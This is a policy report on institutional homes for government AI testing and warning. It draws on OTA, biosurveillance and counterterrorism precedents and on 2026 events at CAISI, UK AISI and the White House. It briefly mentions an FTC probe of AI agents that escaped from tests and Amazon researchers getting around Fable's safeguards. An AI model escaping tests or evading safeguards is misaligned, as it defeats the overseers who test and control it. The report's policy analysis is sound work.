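OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. That is more than twice the $15 million that the US AI testing center could spend in 2026. From 1985, Congress capped OTA's staff at 143, but it also hired contractors and consulted as many as 1,500 outside advisers in some years. OTA published nearly 750 reports and papers in all.

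The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes how this worked in 1980, when Congress considered making manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives to help police trace bombs. The manufacturers said the markers would be costly and wouldn't work. OTA found that the markers could help the police, but that there were real doubts about their safety and cost. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but it didn't have to rely on their claims. In 1983, OTA examined the lie detectors that the Reagan administration wanted to use more widely and found that they couldn't reliably distinguish deception from other stress. Congress temporarily blocked the plan.

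In 1995, Republicans had just won both chambers and were looking for things to cut. In June, the House rejected by one vote, 213 to 214, a plan to save most of OTA, BioWorld reported. It then voted 220 to 204 to move the office's work to the Library of Congress with $15 million. The Senate rejected a similar rescue by 54 votes to 45 on July 20, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close the office. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that they accepted the view of Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, that it was "a luxury". The office, which had cost about 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its supporting agencies, closed on September 29.

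Critics mainly complained that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies, that its reports could take 18 months or more, and that it favored the Democrats, who had controlled at least one chamber from its creation until January 1995. The complaint about slowness was the fairest. The complaint about bias drew mostly on OTA's doubts about President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. OTA's defenders replied that the technology would not have worked as claimed. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, nobody rated OTA "not useful", but that didn't protect it, because it mainly served committee chairs and its own board, and most members of Congress lost little when it closed.

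OTA was also less of a warning agency than the law suggested. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress controlled OTA so tightly that the office mostly answered questions and did little independent monitoring. An agency that studies only what legislators ask about will rarely warn them of a problem they haven't noticed. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to make the office more independent by drawing up its own list of priorities. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* says Peterson was truer to the original idea, but that his plan ignored Congress's other reasons for creating the office.

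The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has taken over much of OTA's work. GAO's science and technology team had 49 people in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025. By early 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and could answer some questions within 24 hours, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). But GAO as a whole is shrinking. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would leave it with about 10% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024.

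Members of both parties introduced a bill on October 29, 2026, to bring OTA back under a new name. The revived office would have to answer requests for technical help within 14 days. It would also have to balance its formal assessments between the two parties' requests as far as practicable, and publish how many it did for each, MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports. These rules address the old complaints about slowness and bias. The bill specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. For now, AI companies' own briefings fill much of the gap in Congress's knowledge of AI, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports.

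### A biosurveillance center without its own data

The National Biosurveillance Integration Center, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is supposed to notice outbreaks that no single agency would recognize. If hospitals report unusual pneumonia cases in a county where farmers have just lost many animals, the health and agriculture departments might each see only half the problem. Congress wrote the center into law in 2007 in an act to carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. It was meant to combine data from across the government with public sources to give early warning of attacks and epidemics.

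In December 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security's biosurveillance center wasn't getting the data and staff it needed from other agencies (FCW, *DHS biosurveillance center not getting enough data, GAO says*, 2009). The center particularly lacked information from the earliest stages of outbreaks, which it considered the most important for its work, according to FEDweek.

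Security Management's *Biosurveillance stays stovepiped* (2010) reports that agencies told the auditors they held back information because they feared the center would release it before they did, or use it in reports that contradicted their own policies or analysis. These fears were reasonable, since a premature report of a cattle disease, for example, could close foreign markets to American beef within hours. Some agencies also said that in a major crisis, when the country would need the center most, they would bypass it and send their data to the department's main operations center.

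The center held daily conference calls and sent its own analysts to work at other agencies, but its officials said these measures couldn't replace having the agencies' experts in the building. GAO's *Biosurveillance* found in September 2015, six years later, that only three of 19 partner agencies had provided a dedicated liaison. Agencies could also coordinate through rival groups. GAO gave Congress several options, including giving the center more power or moving its task elsewhere.

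The center has since improved. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) found that it had taken steps to get more data and staff. Federal officials who knew its reports generally liked them, according to HSToday, but its plans still lacked clear measures of performance. Without them, nobody can tell whether the center warns of outbreaks earlier than its partners would on their own. In September 2026, the department was planning "large investments" in biosurveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*).

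A center that can neither collect data nor demand it depends on whether its partners benefit from sharing. The biosurveillance center asked agencies to risk embarrassment in return for reports that many did not need. It might have done better if it had let each agency review any use of its data before publication, and shown early that combining data revealed things the agencies had missed. An AI testing center faces the same problem with companies, which also fear that officials will publish first or contradict them. The problem is harder in one respect, because a president can order a federal agency to share data but needs legal authority to compel a company.

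### Terrorism before and after September 2001

The failure to share information about terrorists had far worse consequences. In January 2000, the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. In March, it learned that another man from the meeting, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and President Bush set up to investigate the attacks, found that the CIA's counterterrorism center told no one else about this at the time. The agency didn't ask for the two men to be added to the government's watch list until late August 2001, more than 19 months after the meeting.

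The FBI then began looking for Mihdhar, but treated the search as routine. Its headquarters also kept an experienced criminal investigator out of the search because staff misunderstood the rules on separating intelligence from criminal cases. Mihdhar and Hazmi were among the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11.

FBI field offices had other clues. In July, an agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who was learning to fly a large jet despite having little flying experience. The Minneapolis agents didn't know about the Phoenix warning. The commission doubted that any single clue would have been enough to stop the attacks. It concluded that nobody had been responsible for putting the clues together and deciding who should follow them up.

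In its 2004 report, the commission also blamed a lack of imagination. Officials had thought about hijacked planes as weapons but hadn't worked out how such a plot would proceed or what signs it would leave. The commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". In practice, this means having analysts regularly write out how an attack might happen, list its early signs, and tell intelligence collectors to look for them.

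President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center in August 2004, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies work there together and can search many of one another's databases. The center also keeps the government's main database of known and suspected international terrorists. Its director reports to the director of national intelligence on intelligence matters and to the president on planning. The center can plan operations and assign roles to agencies, but it can't direct how they carry out the operations.

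The arrangement faced a severe test on Christmas Day 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up a plane to Detroit with nearly 300 people on board, but his bomb failed to explode properly. Five weeks earlier, his father had told the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared extremists in Yemen had influenced his son. The embassy passed this on, and the new center added the son's name to its database. Agencies also had intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning attacks. Nobody connected the reports, and Abdulmutallab kept his US visa and stayed off the no-fly list.

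A White House review in January 2010 found that the agencies had largely shared what they knew this time, but analysts had failed to connect the information. That May, the Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points where the system had failed. The committee found that the center wasn't properly organized to do its job and that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every threat. The center responded by creating teams whose only task was to follow up leads. But it still couldn't make agencies follow its plans, a weakness that the nonprofit Project on National Security Reform had described in a February 2010 study.

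Shared access to databases therefore solved only part of the problem. In 2001 the clues were in separate offices, and in 2009 they were in a huge collection but no one was assigned to follow them up. The 2009 failure could easily recur with AI. Putting test results, company reports and intelligence in one database would help only if a particular analyst were assigned to connect them and knew whom to call.

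### The four agencies compared

| Agency | Source of information | Technical skill | Independence | Access to decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force detection network | Its own planes and ground stations | High, with help from outside laboratories | Part of the military, but outside scientists checked its findings | The president heard within six days of the alert |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Outside experts, research, and agency data it could demand | High, but no laboratories | Independent of the president, dependent on Congress | Direct, through committees, but slow |
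| Biosurveillance center | Public sources and whatever agencies chose to share | Limited by a lack of staff from other agencies | Part of a department that other agencies didn't fully trust | Mostly through reports to agencies |
| Counterterrorism center | Other agencies' intelligence, much of it searchable directly | High, with analysts from many agencies | Part of the intelligence community | Direct, up to the president |

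The detection network succeeded partly because it had the simplest job of the four. It had to answer one factual question, and its evidence either contained fresh fission products or didn't. The other three had to judge what many uncertain reports meant. But the network was also the only one that collected most of its own evidence, and it got a reliable answer to the president much faster than it could have by asking other agencies for data.

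### How far the comparisons hold for AI

Private companies develop frontier AI, and the government can't examine their unreleased models from the outside. METR's staff needed Anthropic's permission to see that the company's research was speeding up. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking its Chinese developer because the model's weights were openly released, much as Air Force planes over the Pacific had been able to collect debris from a Soviet nuclear test. To learn about closed models, a government can rely on goodwill, as the biosurveillance center did, or on a legal right to information, as OTA could with federal agencies.

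AI also advances much faster than the earlier threats did. The Soviet Union took four years to follow the first American atomic test with its own, while recent open models have matched the cyber skills of the best closed ones in four to seven months. The Air Force got its first network running in less than two years, which was quick for a new government program, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. An AI test can also become too easy within a year, whereas laboratories can look for the same fission products for decades. An AI testing center therefore has to keep spending on new tests long after it opens.

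AI development produces no evidence like the fallout that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test in September 1949. A nuclear explosion also happens at a definite moment, while a model's abilities can improve gradually and depend on how much computing power its user can afford. Officials who wait for a single unmistakable signal may therefore wait too long.

AI models have one advantage over the radioactive samples, which decayed and which laboratories could share only in small amounts. Evaluators in different countries can test identical copies of a model as often as they like, provided its owner agrees or its weights are public. An independent check of a surprising result could therefore take only days, if governments arranged in advance to share the model and the test.

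### The case against precedents

Some historians think officials get history wrong more often than they learn from it. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May describe how people under pressure seize on one striking similarity to a past event and neglect the differences. In one of their cases, from 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed to resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the campaign after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis.

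The CIA's mistake about the Soviet bomb also came partly from a bad analogy. The agency used the Manhattan Project as a timetable because it was the only example of a country building a bomb. But the Soviet Union had advantages the Americans had lacked. It had spies inside the US program, captured German scientists, and access to what the US government had published about the program. It also knew that a bomb would work.

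Analysts can make the same mistake with AI if they assume that Chinese developers will always trail the leaders by the average past lag. A trailing developer can read published research, train on a leader's outputs or steal its weights, and it knows that the ability it wants is possible. The past lag may therefore be too long an estimate for a model that someone is trying especially hard to copy. It may be too short if new defenses or limits on chips are working.

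The choice of cases is also a problem, because all four agencies are American and people remember them mostly for dramatic events. A terrorist plot that analysts stopped may remain classified, and people rarely remember an outbreak that a disease center prevented. A single case can also support opposite advice. OTA's closure could mean that a technical office needs more independence from politicians, or that OTA should have served more of them.

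Wasil and colleagues make the best argument for using precedents. They borrow from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness because experts in those fields also have to prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when. They mostly take methods, such as interviews and drills, that can work even if AI develops differently from earlier dangers. Resident nuclear inspectors, confidential reporting in aviation and intelligence forecasting tournaments are useful for the same reason. A government can try such a method on a small scale and drop it if it fails, whereas it can't check a timetable based on history until the predicted date has passed.

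Governments can turn the lessons of 2001 and 2009 into a test, however little AI has in common with terrorism. An exercise organizer could give a testing center, an intelligence agency and an AI company one piece each of an invented plot, then time how long it takes for one official to get all three and call the people at risk. If it takes three weeks, the government has found a problem it can fix before a real plot.

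## Where to place the work, and how to keep it independent

Governments have to decide which organisation should employ the official who puts test results, company reports and intelligence together. That choice affects what companies will tell the official, which secrets the official can read, who can block a report, and whether anyone in power acts on it. Governments have four main options, and none does well on every count.

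### Four possible homes

| Home | Company trust | Secret intelligence | Public reporting | Protection from political pressure | Influence on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian standards agency | High, because it can't punish anyone | Only what other agencies share | Normal practice | Weak without a law behind it | Low unless senior officials choose to listen |
| Intelligence agency | Mixed | Best of the four | Rare | Moderate | High on security questions |
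| Head of government's office | Depends on the leader's relations with each company | Good, on request | At the leader's discretion | Weakest | Highest, while the leader is interested |
| Separate statutory body | Depends on its powers | Only if the law provides for it | The law can require it | Strongest, though legislators can still close it | Uncertain |

NIST, the US standards agency, can't fine or license AI developers, so a company risks little by showing it a flawed model. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve the power of NIST's AI testing center. But NIST has to rely on other agencies for intelligence. It also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote growth. Transformer notes that this job could conflict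 with safety work, for example if a test result would delay an American product.

The NSA has the opposite strengths. It knows how foreign services attack networks and can test models against secret methods. But companies may hesitate to work with it if they think security officials will judge a model risky and delay its release. Customers abroad may hesitate to rely on its tests. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

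Intelligence agencies also feud with each other. Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* reported in June 2026 that the CIA had stopped contributing to some joint assessments written under the director of national intelligence. The CIA accused a group in the director's office of bypassing the rules for sharing secrets, and the office accused the CIA of withholding intelligence. The account comes from unnamed sources. If it is accurate, a testing center in either agency could have lost access to the other's information.

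Staff in the president's or prime minister's office can get a warning to the leader within hours, but they can also lose their jobs quickly. In January 2025, Trump's national security adviser told about 160 career experts on loan to the National Security Council to work from home while he reviewed staffing, according to AP's *White House sidelines staffers detailed to National Security Council*. Incoming officials had already asked some of the council's staff whom they voted for. A testing center that went through this after each election would keep losing the people who know how its tests work.

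A separate body set up by law can have its own budget, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish, but these protections have limits. Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment several of them and later closed it, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of two independent boards while they challenged their removal. A new body also takes years to build and may struggle to get the White House's attention.

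In November 2026, House members proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board would fall somewhere between a separate body and an ordinary agency. It would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. That should make companies more candid. But the board would begin work only after an incident, so it could not replace a center that tests models before release.

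### How the American center changed

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023 without a law from Congress. This was quick, but it also let a later administration rewrite the institute's mission just as quickly. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. NIST (2025) told its advisers that the center would stay at NIST.

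The renaming changed less than Lutnick's attack on "censorship and regulations" suggested. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the center permanent, said it had kept "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The events of 2026 affected the center much more. Some are on the public record, while others are known only from anonymous officials.

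In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI and left within days. His departure is public, but the reported reasons for it come from anonymous accounts. The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, and some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they thought the dispute led to his removal.

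Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since done both jobs. The center had three heads in about four months, while the government was making its first decisions to restrict American models.

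The center had little say in those decisions, including the order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which its own department issued. Fall reportedly received a briefing on their technical capabilities, and his office seems to have run its own test days before the models went offline. But Transformer concludes that the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the venture capitalist David Sacks.

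In May, the Commerce Department removed from its website a notice about the center's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. People who spoke anonymously to the Wall Street Journal said the White House ordered the removal.

The same people said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied this, saying that the whole administration was "working closely together". Other officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

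The halt was partial. The center published two assessments of Chinese models in July, one of them with its British counterpart. It has also kept publishing guidance, including a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone do a task. NIST is collecting comments on that draft until February 22, 2027. Outsiders can still learn from the center how it tests models and what it found in some Chinese ones, but they learn much less about the American models that most American hospitals and banks use.

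The NSA's role has grown in public documents. Executive Order 14409 has the agency's director designate the covered frontier models. The Wall Street Journal reports that the section on AI threats in a June national security memorandum mentions security officials but not CAISI. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in July the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant in Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, but didn't mention CAISI.

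By October the NSA had its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the federal guidance on AI incidents. That guidance calls for companies to send voluntary reports to both the NSA's center and NIST's, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a center that leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and works with the intelligence agencies on methods. This division of labor is reasonable, but the NSA, which has the classified information, could gradually take over most of the important testing from NIST, which publishes its work.

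The center got its latest name, CAISSI, after an order of September 29, 2026 required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order left the center's duties largely unchanged.

A more important change may have happened without any order. On October 12, The Information cited a White House official who said that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to CNA, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

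All of these sources were anonymous, but some were in the administration and others had left it, and they describe a move in the same direction, so the general account is fairly credible. The details are less certain because it is unclear whether the two stories describe the same arrangement. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center. An informal arrangement is also harder to check than a formal one, because Congress may have no document to request.

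### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

While the center's position weakened, the White House built its own structure. It began with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarizes the four layers of protection the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems. A separate internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. The other two layers are independent outside auditors and oversight by the company's board.

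These promises are sensible, and several respond directly to the summer's break-ins, but the accord has no penalties or timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Trump called the accord "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

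Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. It reports to him and Wiles, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent, and the NSA has a seat. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside advisers.

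The force adopted its charter on October 15, and a report to the president is due within 120 days of that date. The report must cover cybersecurity, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* reports that Politico obtained the charter before its adoption and that three people familiar with the discussions confirmed it was genuine. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave risk management mainly to industry. It is supposed to recommend improvements that agencies can make under existing law, as Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports.

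At its first formal meeting, the force also agreed to commission a separate report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. Stan lists three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research that could be used for good or harm, and "model control and accountability". The last is notable because Lutnick did not include loss of control among the examples of risks he gave the testing center in 2025. But Sacks, who co-chairs the council, has warned that overzealous testing could hinder innovation. Readers of the council's report should check who did the technical work.

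The force has more influence than the testing center ever had, because its members include the people who can act on a warning. But it has no statutory authority and no budget of its own, and it can't make a company hand over a model or a log. Companies may also be cautious because one of its leaders is Ferguson, whose commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped from tests. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objects that the force has no durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times.

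Kupor at least seems to want more than self-reporting. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to say they have done their work, he told CNBC, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials remain able to verify the results. Someone in government would need the skill to verify them, and the four leaders' offices don't specialize in testing frontier models, though Clayton may be able to borrow expertise from the NSA.

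The force's work may end in February 2027. Under the charter, Wiles can extend it or transfer its functions to an agency. A transfer would in effect decide where the United States puts this work, and she could make it without a vote in Congress.

### The British institute

UK AISI began in 2023 as a task force whose chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an ordinary ministry whose job, like the Commerce Department's, includes helping the technology industry grow. The institute has no regulatory powers. Ministers can redirect it too, as Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, did in February 2025 when he replaced "safety" with "security" in its name.

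The British institute's formal position is much the same as the American center's, but it has better connections. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helps the institute judge what test results mean for real networks. The institute can therefore get advice based on secret intelligence and reach the prime minister without being part of an intelligence agency or the prime minister's office.

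There is decent evidence that companies and government listen to the institute. System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list flaws that it found, and the cyber center published advice to British organizations alongside the Zero Energy results. According to Transformer, the institute also has more influence across government than its American counterpart and contributes to the work of regulators. There is less evidence that its findings have changed a law or stopped a release.

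The British body lost access to Anthropic's newest model in September 2026 despite its good connections. The British case also shows only that this arrangement works when the government wants it to. A prime minister who lost interest could end most of these ties by changing a few appointments.

### How much to keep secret

The best reason to classify a test is that its details can help an attacker. If the NSA published the tasks it uses to measure models' hacking ability, foreign intelligence services could see which attacks the agency recognizes and which it doesn't. Developers could also train their models on the tasks. Hickok, who criticizes the classified tests, accepts that publishing the details could help adversaries.

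Hickok objects that almost everything else about the tests is secret too. Executive Order 14409 does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role, and Hickok expects freedom of information requests to fail. Security staff at power companies may not learn the results, even though they would have to defend against the models. Developers' own staff may not learn them either if they lack clearances.

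Secrecy also hides mistakes. UK AISI's simulated network had a misconfigured router, which outsiders know about only because the institute disclosed it. A similar fault in a classified test could make a weak model look dangerous or hide a real danger, and perhaps only a few dozen people could notice.

AP compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. AI test scores can be shared in the same way, but publishing the methods is riskier because a detailed record of a successful hack shows readers how to repeat it, while a crash test doesn't help anyone attack other cars. Officials could keep the tasks, the attack methods and any unpatched flaws secret, and publish the model's name, the test date, the success rate and the known faults in the test. UK AISI already publishes most of these details for its own simulations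 without giving readers a usable attack.

Some results shouldn't be published right away. If a test shows that a model can break a widely used program, the program's maker needs time to fix it before anyone announces the result. That justifies a delay of weeks or months with a fixed end, but not an open-ended halt like the one reported in June.

### Whether to be close to the president

Some people think the center might get more attention, and perhaps more money, if it moved closer to Trump, AP reports. The White House official who spoke to The Information said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. The events of June support this view, since officials restricted two of the world's most capable models while the government's own testers had little part in the discussion.

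Critics fear that the White House will politicize the findings, or soften them to please the industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but a director left within days and there has been a long gap in reports on American models. Such pressure can influence reports even if nobody edits them. AP reported in 2025 that questions about loyalty at the National Security Council could make new experts less willing to raise concerns. An evaluator who saw what happened to Burns might likewise describe a bad result more gently.

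The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Somebody has to explain test results to the president's staff, and that person should work close to them. The people who run the tests don't need to, and they can do better work if a bad result can't get them fired. A government could keep the testers in NIST and send one or two of them to the White House for a year at a time. Moving three senior officials out of a center that had slightly over 20 staff a year earlier is a much larger loss to the center.

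It would also help if the center finished each report and sent it to the relevant committees of Congress before White House officials could comment on it. The officials could still disagree with a finding, but they would have to do so openly.

### The bills in Congress

Two House proposals would write the center's duties into law. The House science committee unanimously approved one of them, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 25, 2026. The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice its current appropriation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have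 supported the amendment.

The lower figure came partly from a House rule. Transformer reports that the rule stops bills from authorizing more than the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The same bill orders a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or to a standalone agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, Defense or State instead. Energy is the strongest candidate of the three because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers.

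The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published as a draft of nearly 270 pages on June 4, is much broader. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. That totals $300 million, compared with $60 million under the other bill. The draft would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and the center would license the private organizations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice.

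That last task would make the center partly a regulator, because it could withdraw an auditor's license. Companies might then become more guarded with it. The draft ran into trouble over a separate provision, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. Most Democrats thought this ban went too far, and the sponsors tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

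One result was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February, two senators from each party introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also make the center permanent. A committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law.

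Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte hopes the House will pass this summer's bill, which includes $100 million a year for the center, before the new Congress meets on January 3, Vedomosti reported on November 24 (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't become law by then expires and must be reintroduced.

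The center has a fairly good chance of being written into law in the new Congress, since members of both parties have backed it and Kratsios has called doing so important. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founders of a House AI safety caucus formed on November 19 are Republicans. The larger bills are less certain because Trump can veto them. Incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI, which would take work from their own committees.

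A law that only made the center permanent would stop a president from abolishing it by memo, but it would not have kept Burns in his job or the reports on the website. To protect the director and the reports, Congress would also have to set a fixed term for the director, set a deadline for publishing an unclassified summary of each test, and give the Government Accountability Office the right to inspect the classified summaries. These provisions would cost little and would matter as much with a budget of $20 million as with $100 million.

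## From warning to decision

Legal protection for a testing center's reports can't make anyone act on them. A correct warning may change nothing because nobody is responsible for acting on it or nobody has decided how serious a danger must be before the government steps in. Officials may also hesitate if acting would hurt a company or policy they care about, and they may not believe a warning after several false alarms. The US government ran into most of these problems between April and July 2026, when it had to decide what to do about Anthropic's Mythos models.

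### Eight weeks from the preview to an executive order

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Instead, it gave about 50 partners access through its Project Glasswing program so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that 99% of the flaws still had no patch a week later. The count of flaws comes from Anthropic, but the model's results on UK AISI's simulated networks make it believable.

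Anthropic says it briefed senior officials, CISA and CAISI before it gave the model to anyone outside the company. It briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on May 7 and 8, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

CISA, the agency that helps banks and power plants defend themselves, got a briefing but no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on April 21 that the NSA was already using the model and that CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, though it is unclear whether that explains the delay. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA's access had only recently become imminent. Federal technology leaders had also complained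 in private that the national cyber director's office hadn't properly explained how to use the model to look for flaws.

The government also had to weigh the warning against other aims. In May, President Trump put off signing an executive order on advanced models because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted to cut the period of government access in the draft from 90 days to 14. Trump signed the final order on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

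### One day from a phone call to a ban

Trust between Anthropic and the security agencies was already low. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad, and officials had approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut the firm off quickly when asked. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the next release. The main events then followed within a month:

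- June 9: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected.
- June 11: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
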